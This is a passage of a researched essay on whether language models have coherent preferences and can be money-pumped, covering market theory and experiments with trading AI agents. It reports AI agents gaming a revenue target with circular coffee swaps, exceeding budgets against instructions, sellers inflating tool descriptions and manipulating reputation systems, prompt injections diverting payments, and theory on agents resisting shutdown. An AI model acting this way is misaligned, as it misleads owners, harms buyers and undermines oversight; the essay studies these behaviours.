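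Preferences look much more consistent when the options are simple. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models choices between investments described only by expected return and standard deviation. Every model preferred investments with higher returns and less risk, and few of their preferences formed cycles. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1, where 1 means no cycles, and four models scored 1.

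These models had to answer immediately with a single letter, so Buchanan and Foster's results seem to conflict with those in *Sparks of Rationality*. In that paper, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models complied more when they reasoned first. They thought that models without reasoning often failed even basic requirements. The most likely explanation is that two numbers are easy to trade off without much thought, while Tak and colleagues' questionnaires covered more kinds of choice. Buchanan and Foster also use some of the same terms differently. For example, their "completeness" score measures how reliably a model answers with one of the letters on offer, so a model with a preferential gap could get a perfect score.

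The order of the options had a large effect. When both investments were identical, most of the models nearly always picked the same letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that this costs the model nothing, since it gets the same investment either way. They removed the effect from their transitivity scores by asking each question in both orders and combining the answers. But an agent in use normally sees its options in only one order. Suppose it values three investments equally but favours whichever is listed first by two cents. A seller who always lists the new investment first could charge it a cent for each swap and, after three swaps, return it to its original investment three cents poorer, even though it would score well in the transitivity test.

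Adding a third, clearly worse investment also changed how strongly the models favoured one of the first two over the other, but it rarely reversed their choice unless those two were close. For an agent with plenty of resources, a mistake between two nearly equal options is the easiest kind to absorb, as long as nobody can make it repeat the mistake many times.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion with a different method. They told eight models to score as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty such as deletion, shutdown or reduced computing power, graded from 0 to 10. In a sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time. They found meaningful trade-offs in five of the 48 combinations of model and version, and no trade-offs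 in 26.

Many of those 26 cases could be coherent. A model that takes three points whatever happens to its computing power may have no preference about computing power, and the instructions told it to maximize points. Claude Opus 4.1 never changed its choice in several versions of the game, but switched sharply in the version with deletion. Better evidence of inconsistency comes from cases where a model accepted a penalty, refused a milder one and accepted a harsher one again. About 46% of the combinations had irregular patterns, though with 50 answers at each grade, some of the smaller reversals are probably due to chance.

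So a model can seem coherent when it compares two numbers and incoherent when it compares religious freedom with an endangered species, and both studies can be right. Ajayi and colleagues found large differences between subjects. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on outcomes about life and species but only 39% on outcomes about personal freedom. Nobody has shown which of these tests best predicts what an agent will lose in practice.

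### Errors that vary

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses the word "incoherence" in a different sense. It divides a model's errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. It defines error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 12, so its squared error is 4, all of it bias, and its error-incoherence is 0. Another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Its average answer is correct, but its squared error is also 4, all of it variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

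An agent with firm cyclic preferences resembles the first model, because it makes the same circular trades every time. An agent that satisfies every axiom but sometimes makes mistakes in carrying out its choices resembles the second. *The Hot Mess of AI* finds that how error-incoherence changes with capability depends on the difficulty of the task. This result is therefore little evidence about money pumps. It is more relevant to whether an AI system that goes wrong will pursue a bad goal steadily or fail in a different way each time.

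### Fining a model for inconsistency

A developer can train a model to be consistent even if no trader ever exploits it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes computing how far a model's answers are from satisfying the axioms, then using the result as a test or as a penalty in training. Because this doesn't require knowing the correct answers, it would be useful for long-range forecasts, whose outcomes nobody knows yet, and for preferences, which have no correct answer. The proposal draws on Afriat's theorem about consumer choice and on the theory of Dutch books.

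Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that Andrews did not train any models this way. Dragonevskiy did, and also gives a reason why ordinary training may not be enough. Language models first learn to predict text. Suppose half the text comes from an author who believes some claim and writes formally 80% of the time, and the other half from an author who denies it and writes informally 80% of the time. A perfect predictor will then give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. A bettor can ask informally to buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 20 cents, ask formally to sell one for 80 cents, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

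The predictor's probabilities are accurate for the text, but a user's style isn't evidence about whether the claim is true. A larger model trained on the same text would learn the same two probabilities, so Dragonevskiy concludes that only a penalty for disagreement between contexts will remove the profit. But developers train models further after this first stage, and his theorem doesn't cover the effects of that training.

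In his main experiment, Dragonevskiy trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on factual questions. Ten of the training runs rewarded only correct answers. They raised accuracy from 55% to 83% but made the model less coherent on some questions it hadn't practised, such as those comparing the lengths of three rivers two at a time. The average guaranteed profit on these questions rose from 0.0036 to 0.020.

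The other runs also penalized the model for whatever a simple bettor could win from it. In two of four runs with an early version of this penalty, the model learned to avoid it without keeping track of the truth. For example, a model can do this by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, which is coherent but useless.

Dragonevskiy then added a reward for accurate probabilities and ran the experiment ten more times. The typical guaranteed profit from asking about a claim and its negation fell from 0.282 in the runs without the penalty to 0.0015. The profit from asking the same question in two formats fell from 0.116 to 0.041. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 85%. In a later check, the reward for accurate probabilities explained part of the first improvement but none of the second.

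The results were less clear with a model of 7 billion parameters. The negation profit fell to zero, but the profit across formats fell by a factor of 1.9, just short of Dragonevskiy's preset target of 2. Accuracy fell too far on average, and in one of the four runs it dropped to 51%. He also found that before this training, the model's answers had expressed near-certainty about almost everything. Such a model can look coherent because it rates a claim "certainly true" and its negation "certainly false", whether or not its answers on the subject are reliable. A developer who rewarded coherence alone might increase this indiscriminate certainty.

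A single author ran these experiments on small models, training beliefs rather than preferences. Buchanan and Foster report that they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to have either of two attitudes to risk, and that its investment choices closely matched the targets. This shows that a developer can train a consistent preference into a model in one narrow area. Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their ladders to train more coherent values, but leave this for future work.

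A developer therefore has some of the tools to correct inconsistency, and they don't depend on the agent's resources. But the developer may lack a reason to use them. Customers can check whether a forecast came true, but they seldom ask the same question in two formats to see if the answers agree.

### Reasons to leave gaps

A developer might also want some preferences to stay incomplete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarizes results Thornley has proved about this. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. An agent that makes fine enough distinctions to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

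Making the agent indifferent between finishing a job and being shut down isn't a robust solution, because if the job becomes worth a dollar more, the agent has a reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. If the agent has a preferential gap between the two instead, the extra dollar doesn't give it that reason, and Thornley's rule about options already turned down can protect it from a sure loss.

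Benavoli and colleagues argue for incomplete preferences for a different reason. Developers commonly train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, and usually don't let them say they can't compare the two. Someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A system learning from her choices will then treat her as irrational, which in their model can weaken its reason to leave decisions to her. They therefore want the system to represent that she can't compare some options.

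Benavoli and colleagues would give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's other tasks. This violates continuity, so the agent might use all its resources to make disobedience very slightly less likely. Their argument is a mathematical proof, which doesn't show whether a trained model will keep the preference gaps or the priority it was meant to have.

Gaps also complicate the evidence on language models. In the ladder experiment, a model had to choose even if it had no preference. A model with a gap between B and both versions of A might pick A over B in one question and B over the improved A in another, and so appear to have a cycle. However, the models usually made the same choice nearly every time, which would be unlikely if they were picking at random. But a model with no preference could still choose consistently out of a fixed habit, such as responding to a particular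 word.

### What would settle the trend

To find out whether models are becoming more coherent, researchers could give the same questions to several generations of models from the same developer, with reasoning on and off. They would need to measure capability by performance on other tasks, since the number of parameters is misleading when small models learn from large ones. They should also keep some question types secret, so that developers can't train on them.

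Researchers should let the models answer "neither". They could then improve one option slightly and ask again, to distinguish a gap in a model's preferences from indifference. A model has cyclic preferences if it firmly chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, regardless of the order in which the options appear. Researchers could also repeat each question to measure how much of the inconsistency is noise.

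None of this measures a loss rate. To measure one, researchers would have to give an agent a budget and a long series of offers, some of which would complete a cycle. They could run the test with and without a record of the agent's earlier trades, since models seem to be more consistent when they can see their answers together.

Tests should also vary the size of the budget and of the possible losses. If agents avoid a cycle that would lose them a tenth of their budget but keep repeating one that loses a millionth, that supports the slack argument. If newer models avoid both, even in areas where nobody trained them to be consistent, Omohundro's prediction becomes more plausible. If only the models trained with a penalty improve, the trend will depend mainly on whether developers choose to use one.

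## Whether markets exploit inconsistent traders or protect them

A bettor could have locked in a profit against every model that Andrews and Sarkar tested, but nobody placed the bets. In a real market somebody might, and the agent's losses would then depend partly on who else was trying to trade with it.

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of a man who wrongly believes eating an apple will save his life. He would pay $10 million for one, but he pays the ordinary price because sellers in a competitive market charge everyone the same. If he believes only one farmer's apples will save him, and the farmer knows this, the farmer can charge him a fortune.

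### Two traders and a coffee drinker

A trader with no competitors can charge the coffee drinker a full cent for each of the three swaps in her cycle. If a second trader has the same cups, that trader can charge half a cent and still make money, and the first can then charge a quarter of a cent. If swapping costs the traders nothing, the price falls to about zero. The drinker may keep swapping, but she loses almost nothing each time she gets back to her first cup.

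If each swap costs the traders a tenth of a cent, she pays about 0.3 cents a cycle and they make no profit. The second trader only has to offer the same swap at an ordinary price, which he can do without knowing that her preferences are cyclic.

In a competitive equilibrium, prices balance supply and demand, and everyone does what seems best to them at those prices. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a general result that no consumer in such an equilibrium takes part in a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she owned at the start. A monopolist could exploit some of the same consumers.

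Their theorem is about people whose tastes change over time, so it doesn't cover the coffee drinker. If all three cups cost the same, she always prefers another cup to the one she is holding, so her demand never settles. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, cite a result that an equilibrium may not exist when preferences over time are intransitive. The coffee example shows how competition removes a trader's profit, but it doesn't show that a market with such a customer would reach equilibrium.

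### Trading against tomorrow's self

Laibson's lecture notes include an example that the theorem does cover. A man has 3 units of food for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. On day 1 his utility is

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts he eats on each day. Today therefore counts twice as much as either later day. On day 2 he will again count the current day double, but on day 1 he wrongly expects to weigh days 2 and 3 equally.

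| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader offers the man a more even split of food over the last two days and keeps some of the food. On day 2 the man wants to eat more straight away, so the trader trades him back roughly the old split and keeps some more. He ends up with less food on every day than he started with, and about 5.6% less in total. Competing traders let him exchange one day's food for another's one for one, so he can make the first trade and then reverse it without losing food. Even the single trader can't exploit a man who correctly predicts his day-2 preferences.

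Avoiding a Dutch book doesn't guarantee a good result. If the man starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5, competitive trading again takes him to 3, 2 and 1. He still has 6 units, but the new split is worse than the old one by his day-1, day-2 and day-3 preferences. He would have done better if nobody had traded with him.

As Selden and Wei explain, the theorem assumes that consumers know current and future prices and that their preferences are time-separable, meaning that the value of eating on one day doesn't depend on how much they eat on another.

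Selden and Wei adapt an example from Laibson and Yariv in which the second assumption fails. On day 1 a woman cares only about what she will eat on day 3. On day 2 her utility is ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, with α between 0 and 1. Suppose α is ½, food costs the same each day, and she eats nothing on day 1. If she reaches day 2 with one unit of wealth, she will spend it all that day, leaving nothing for day 3. If she reaches it with half a unit, she will save it all. So if she starts with one unit, her best plan on day 1 is to throw half of it away. Selden and Wei note that a consumer with these preferences can lose wealth at equilibrium prices.

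Trading also has to be free. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading has a cost, Dutch books are plausible only if people are wrong about their own future behaviour. Suppose each trade costs the man in the table 0.01 units. He pays 0.01 to even out the last two days and another 0.01 to change them back. He wouldn't have paid for the first trade if he had known he would reverse it. The fees may cover only the traders' costs, so he can lose a little each time he makes and reverses a trade without anyone exploiting him. His situation is similar to that of an agent that loses $10 a year out of a million dollars.

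A person with consistent preferences can also make this mistake. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) model a competitive credit market in which borrowers' preferences are consistent over time, but borrowers may overestimate their chance of being patient later. One limiting case of the model corresponds to a fully naive borrower like Laibson's man. So when someone borrows and regrets it, the cause may be a bad forecast, and the regret may not be evidence about whether their preferences are coherent.

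### Losses that survive competition

Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, studied people who buy a lottery ticket if the one earlier buyer they look at did well. Suppose a ticket pays its buyer $1 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses $200 in the other. It loses $1.01 on average, but 99 newcomers out of 100 will meet a satisfied customer.

Rubinstein and Spiegler showed that such buyers can be exploited through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value. For example, Anna buys a worthless token for $10 and sells it to Ben for $12. Carl hears that Anna made $2, so he buys it from Ben for $14. This can go on until nobody wants the token, and whoever holds it then loses everything he paid.

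A second seller wouldn't protect Carl as it protects the coffee drinker, because Carl doesn't compare prices and the rise in price persuades him to buy. Laibson and Yariv also assume that consumers know future prices, and Carl's mistake violates that assumption, so the two results are compatible. But Carl goes wrong by drawing a conclusion from a single case, which he could do even with transitive preferences. The model is therefore better evidence that markets fail to protect people from bad reasoning than that they exploit incoherent preferences.

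Competition can also eliminate the seller's profit while some customers still lose money, as Laibson's notes describe for bank accounts. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run. Half the customers overlook the extra fees and end up paying $80, while the other half avoid the fees through effort worth $10. Competition pushes the basic charge down to $60, where the bank breaks even. The careless customers pay $140 in total and subsidize the careful ones.

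A new bank could charge a flat $100 and warn everyone about its rival's fees, but it wouldn't win customers, because people who understand the fees do better to keep the rival's $60 account and avoid them. No bank gains by educating careless customers, so their mistake can last as long as they can afford it.

Laibson also describes 80 eBay auctions in which researchers varied the shipping charge. A sale brought in $7.54 with free shipping and $10.14, including shipping, with a $3.99 charge. Bidders didn't lower their bids enough to offset the charge, even though they had plenty of other sellers to choose from.

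More competitors may not protect buyers much if buyers misjudge what they are buying. A seller can charge extra because some buyers will overrate its version of the product. In the models Laibson summarizes, going from 10 sellers to 1,000 cuts the mark-up to a hundredth of its original size if buyers' errors are spread evenly over a fixed range, but only by about half if the errors follow a bell curve.

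### What a pump requires of its victim

Even a trader with no competitors can exploit someone with inconsistent preferences only if that person keeps accepting the trades. A contributor to the online discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out that someone with cyclic preferences about pizza toppings can refuse the trade. But he has to know what offers are coming, or at least remember the earlier ones.

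Philosophers have tried to design money pumps that work on more careful victims. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, describes a series of choices in which an agent with cyclic preferences defeats itself by reasoning backwards from the last choice, the method that saves it from the standard pump. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that people who prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, or the reverse, will give up, for no gain, what they could have kept for free. Their argument also drops the requirement that the victims assume they will choose rationally after making an irrational choice.

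These pumps require less of the victim but may require more of the trader. In Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, the drinker pays a cent to keep A because she foresees that refusing would leave her with B. This works only if the trader controls what she can get after she refuses, which a trader with competitors nearby usually doesn't.

### People whom experimenters pumped

Preference reversal is an inconsistency that experimenters can produce reliably enough to exploit. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) used a safer bet with an 81% chance of £4 and a long shot with a 19% chance of £18. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot when they price each bet separately.

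Suppose Tom prefers the safer bet but values the long shot at £5 and the safer bet at £3. A trader can sell him the long shot for £5, give him the safer bet in exchange for it, and then buy the safer bet back for £3. Tom now has neither bet and is £2 poorer.

Economists were writing about such trades by 1985, when Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien published *Preference reversal and arbitrage*. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990), the experimenters forced people who gave inconsistent answers through losing cycles of trades. According to Loomes and colleagues, these people quickly learned to give answers that the experimenters couldn't exploit, and applied what they had learned to new pairs of bets.

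Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001) found in *Rationality spillovers* that the lesson also carried over to hypothetical choices with experiences as prizes, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People changed mainly by valuing the long shot less. Cherry and Shogren later got similar effects by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without taking anyone's money. They also found that people who had been through real or hypothetical pumps tended to value other unlikely prizes less.

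Chu and Chu's participants couldn't stop trading, since the experimenters made the trades for them, so they had to change their answers. But they may have learned a rule, such as "don't put a high price on a long shot", without deciding what they wanted. The lower values they gave other unlikely prizes fit this explanation, although they could also mean that people had been overrating unlikely prizes all along.

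Outside the laboratory, people with inconsistent preferences can refuse to trade. Loomes and colleagues think obvious money pumps are rare in ordinary life except in confidence tricks, and that people protect themselves more by ignoring doorstep and e-mail offers than by making their preferences consistent. Levy (2014) makes the related philosophical point in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* that an agent can escape exploitation without resolving the irrationality that exposed it to exploitation. But someone who ignores every stranger to avoid losing $10 may also miss a $50 discount.

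Loomes and colleagues tested what happens in a market where nobody runs a money pump. They put 175 students into groups of five or seven to buy and sell the two bets in auctions. Each auction ran for six rounds, and the market price was the middle bid or asking price. At the end, the students chose between the bets.

In the first round, 49 students chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the long shot, and 10 did the opposite. By the sixth round the numbers were 42 and 19, so the total number of inconsistent students had risen from 59 to 61. With buying prices, it rose from 49 to 53. Trading experience did shrink another anomaly, the gap between what people would pay for a bet and what they would accept for it.

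The auctions may have had little effect on reversals because many mistakes in them cost nothing. If a student thinks a bet is worth £3 but bids £3.50, and the market price is £4, she doesn't buy it and has nothing to learn from. A market that protects people from their inconsistencies may therefore leave them in place.

Some preference reversals may be random errors. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, re-examined earlier experiments and found that when payments gave people a reason to reveal their true values, a model of stable preferences plus random error fitted the results as well as any model could. A trader can't exploit random errors as reliably as a stable cycle of preferences, because the victim may not repeat them.

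### Many traders taking a little each

Suppose an agent would notice after a round or two that a trader was pumping it, and leave. It might not notice a thousand traders who each took a cent a day. Together they would take $3,650 a year, or about 0.4% of a million dollars. Each would make only $3.65, too little to repay a person for studying the agent's preferences but perhaps enough for software.

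The thousand traders can make much money from the agent only if they don't compete with each other. If they all offer the same swap at the same time, they undercut each other and the agent pays almost nothing. If it meets them one by one and can't compare offers, each can charge what a monopolist would. The traders can exploit the agent without meaning to or knowing about the cycle. If one sells it C for A, another B for C and a third A for B, each for a cent, the agent ends up with A again and is three cents poorer.

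The agent can still detect the loss without identifying anyone, by checking whether it owns the same goods as last month but has less money. This check is easy if the agent holds three cups, but harder if it also makes thousands of useful purchases.

Traders may also overlook chances for riskless profit. Bossaerts, Shachat and Xie (2018), in *Arbitrage Opportunities*, designed a laboratory market in which such chances kept appearing. Relaxing the rules on collateral and on selling borrowed assets made no statistically significant difference. An inconsistent agent may therefore escape exploitation because other traders don't notice its inconsistency, but for the same reason it can't count on a rival to offer it a better price.

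### What would settle it

Researchers could find people or AI agents whose preferences still form cycles when the questions are repeated, give each a budget, and assign them at random to different markets. Some would meet a single trader, some would meet two traders whose offers they could compare, and some would meet two traders at different times. If competition protects inconsistent participants, those who can compare offers should lose little more than the cost of trading, while those who face a single trader should lose much more. Varying the trading fees would show how much participants lose even when no trader profits from them.

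The participants should be free to leave, and some of the offers should benefit them. Afterwards, the researchers could ask them to choose among the same goods again, with no trader present. If their choices no longer form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, the losses made them more coherent. If their choices still form a cycle but they refuse the swaps, they have only stopped trading, and the good offers they turned down are part of the harm from their inconsistency.

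## What happens when AI agents trade with one another

Several groups of researchers have let AI agents trade with one another and recorded how they did. Most weren't looking for money pumps, so we have to ask what explains each result. Suppose an agent pays $12 for a lamp that another agent could have bought for $10. It may have bargained badly, it may have a bias, such as taking whichever offer arrives first, or the purchase may have been one step in a money pump.

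### Weaker models get worse prices

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran one of these markets with real goods. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

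Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus versions counted, and nobody knew which until the end. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is more than a fifth of the $12 median price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic warns that the agents chose their own deals, so part of Opus's advantage may come from finding better opportunities.

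In the version that counted, the average employee sold 2.7 items and bought as many. At that rate, having Haiku instead of Opus would cost someone about $14 in a week. Haiku listed a lab-grown ruby at $40 and sold it for $35 after a buyer negotiated, while Opus listed the same ruby at $60 and got $65 because several buyers wanted it. But nothing suggests that Haiku had cyclic preferences, since a seller with perfectly coherent preferences can also ask too little.

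One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, so the agent probably didn't know about the first snowboard.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *The Automated but Risky Game*, which simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price. DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, paid about 9.5% less on average when buying from three weaker models than when buying from a copy of itself. When the weaker models bought from DeepSeek-R1, they paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did when buying from its copy.

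The 9.5% is a fall in the sale price, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost profit. The seller's costs stay the same, so profit falls by a larger percentage. If a shop pays $800 for a laptop and sells it for $905 instead of $1,000, the price falls by 9.5% and the profit by almost half. The comparison covers only the 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed, and the average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates the result.

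Some models also made deals that their instructions ruled out. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over budget in almost 12% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in almost 8% as a seller. Some buyers paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. Selling at a loss is a dominated strategy for a seller that cares only about profit, since it could have refused the deal. But a seller can do this in a single trade, without having cyclic preferences.

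Special-purpose software can bargain better than many language models. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, built nine negotiating programs for a simulated freight market, in which shippers and carriers agree on prices and a matching procedure then pairs them up. They also tested nine language models against three of the programs, with 40 negotiations for each model and role. Against the two strongest programs, the models lost 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One of these two programs predicts the other side's next offer by fitting a straight line to its previous ones, and the second was trained to imitate the first.

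Qwen2.5-7B bargained weakly when it played a carrier. It found a customer every time but charged $136 less than the route's reference price on average, whereas the imitating program charged $69 more.

The result may not apply to today's leading models. The largest model in the tournament had 72 billion parameters, and another almost always ran out of time because the researchers' computer was too slow for it. Llama 3.3 70B made the highest average profit of any participant in the shipper's role, but its lead was not statistically significant. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also work for a company that develops negotiating software.

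The tournament also suggests that skill may not matter much when one side is scarce. When there were too few carriers, none of the nine programs playing shippers made significantly more profit than any other. A program that had trained only in one-to-one negotiations found a customer 62% of the time in a balanced market, but only 16% of the time when carriers had to compete for too few shippers. It had learned to hold out for a good price but not to account for rivals who might undercut it.

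### Taking the first offer

Bias has the clearest effect in a simulated market of restaurants and building contractors. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave an agent to each of up to 100 customers and up to 300 businesses. A customer's agent could search for businesses, ask about prices and services, receive proposals and pay for one. When choosing among the three most suitable businesses, agents using GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash got almost the best possible results for their customers.

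The agents usually took the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and the type of business, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The order of the search results had much less effect on the leading models' choices, so the agents were reacting to when a proposal arrived.

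The agents seem to have lost by taking the first acceptable offer, though doing so can be sensible if waiting has a drawback or the offers are all similar. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that compared its options properly should not do so much worse with more of them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list makes an unsuitable business more likely to reply first.

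An agent that always takes the first offer may buy lunch from restaurant A on Monday and restaurant B on Tuesday, even if their menus and prices haven't changed. No fixed ranking of the two meals explains both choices. The agent can't trade Monday's lunch back, so no one can exploit it through a cycle of trades. But a restaurant that always replies first can charge it $12 for a $10 meal, which would cost a daily customer $730 a year. This bias could lead to a money pump only if the agent held something it could keep exchanging, such as investments.

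The same bias can make an agent's preferences look cyclic when they are not. Suppose a researcher has a model choose between A and B, then between B and C, then between C and A, presenting the options in that order. If the model always takes the first option in each pair, it will seem to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of models that book services for people, therefore counts a model's choices as evidence of its preferences only if the model doesn't simply take the first proposal.

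*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much a marketing cue is worth to a seller by finding the price increase it can offset. For example, if a model is as likely to buy a $20 kettle with a "bestseller" badge as an identical $17 kettle without one, the badge lets the seller charge $3 more. Researchers could use the same method to compare the cost of a bias with the cost of a preference cycle. They would have to control for the order of the options, because the models in this study strongly favoured those that appeared early.

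In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues had some businesses use dishonest descriptions, which contained false claims of awards, invented reviews, made-up warnings about competitors, or prompt injections (text designed to override the agent's instructions). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and some smaller models were much easier to mislead, and prompt injections often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Coherent preferences would not have protected the victims of this fraud.

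### Coffee that goes round in a circle

Two agents in *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee industry, traded in a circle. Each ran a roasting company and had a target of $20,000 in revenue. One, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, offered to swap 30 kg of roasted coffee with the other, each charging $1,000 a kilogram. Each company would then record $30,000 in revenue and have as much coffee as before. When both companies ran on Astra, they made a trade like this in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but turned the offer down.

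Each trade helped the two Astra agents meet their target, and neither lost anything it had been told to care about, though someone who saw only the record of trades might conclude that both had cyclic preferences. Any harm would fall on owners who thought revenue showed how well the business was doing.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real money pump. The researchers asked models how much a person would pay for various items, and what payment would make the person indifferent to exchanging one item for another. They found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers.

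Suppose a shopping agent relies on a model that values a basic tent at $100 and a better one at $140, but values the upgrade from one to the other at $50. A trader can sell the agent the basic tent for $100, charge $50 for the upgrade and buy the better tent back for $140. The agent then has no tent and is $10 poorer. Ford and colleagues collected stated values, not trades, so their results don't show that an agent would make all three trades. An agent that remembered what it had paid might refuse the last trade.

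### Copying the richest agent

Losses in a single market do not show whether the losing agents will disappear. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market with a simple form of selection. Its 25 agents are divided equally among five models, and each has a skill such as coding or data analysis. Agents receive tasks that they must hire others to do. The others bid for the work, and the hiring agent inspects the result and then pays between half and all of the agreed price. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and adds a copy of the richest, with the same model and skills.

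The main experiment can't show what this selection did, because Liu and colleagues didn't run the same market without it. The experiment lasted 24 rounds, so the market replaced at most four agents. They also compared the market with a version in which agents did their own tasks. The market produced 58% more surplus (the value of the work minus the computing costs) per completed task. It also spread wealth more evenly, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 instead of 0.42, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same amount. But trading could have caused these differences even if the market had never copied an agent.

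Liu and colleagues also ran a version that selected for wealth six times as fast, replacing three agents every three rounds. Both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply. One likely reason is that agents had come to rely on repeated dealings with the same partners, and rapid replacement broke up these relationships. Another is that an agent's wealth after three rounds may depend mostly on luck, in which case the replacements were often copies of lucky agents instead of good ones.

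Agents that paid their contractors a larger share of the agreed price tended to finish richer, with a correlation of 0.438. Liu and colleagues conclude that the market eventually pushes out agents that pay unfairly. If so, copying the richest agents should spread fair payment. But wealth may instead be the cause of fair payment, since a rich agent can more easily afford to pay in full.

The hiring agents paid less than the agreed price for 14% of the adequate work. The contractors lost this money because they were in a weak bargaining position, having to finish the work before the hiring agents decided what to pay. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether any agent's preferences were consistent, so their results don't show whether this kind of selection would remove a preference cycle.

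### Who would look for a cycle

None of these markets contained a trader that set out to find cyclic preferences. Bales doubts that a trader would often have the knowledge, motive and goods to exploit them. Fast software makes that knowledge much easier to get.

With 100 goods there are 4,950 pairs to compare. If each question costs a tenth of a cent, a seller can ask a model about every pair for $4.95 and then search the answers for cycles. The seller doesn't need the buyer's cooperation if it can question the same model privately. It can then try any cycle it finds on everyone who uses that model. Taking one cent from each of a million customers would bring in $10,000. But the customers' own instructions might change the model's preferences, so a cycle found in private may not exist in every copy.

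Inconsistent beliefs can be even easier to find. Dragonevskiy points out that for simple pairs, such as a claim and its negation, a formula gives the most profitable bet. A trader would need to learn to find inconsistencies only if they were hidden in ordinary text.

AI sellers also look for some weaknesses without being told to. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents sold software tools to two coding agents, one using Claude Opus 5 and the other GPT-5.6 Sol. The sellers began rewriting their tools' descriptions to influence the buyers. The original descriptions of Instagram tools made almost no unsupported claims, but some sellers' final descriptions averaged about one for every two tools. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that sellers also tried to manipulate a market's reputation system without instructions. They concentrated on the weaknesses buyers were least likely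 to detect, such as the delay before the first ratings appear.

However, an agent can know what the other side wants and still not profit from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents information about their negotiating partners' preferences. The agents understood it and took it into account early in their reasoning, but they didn't reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the result.

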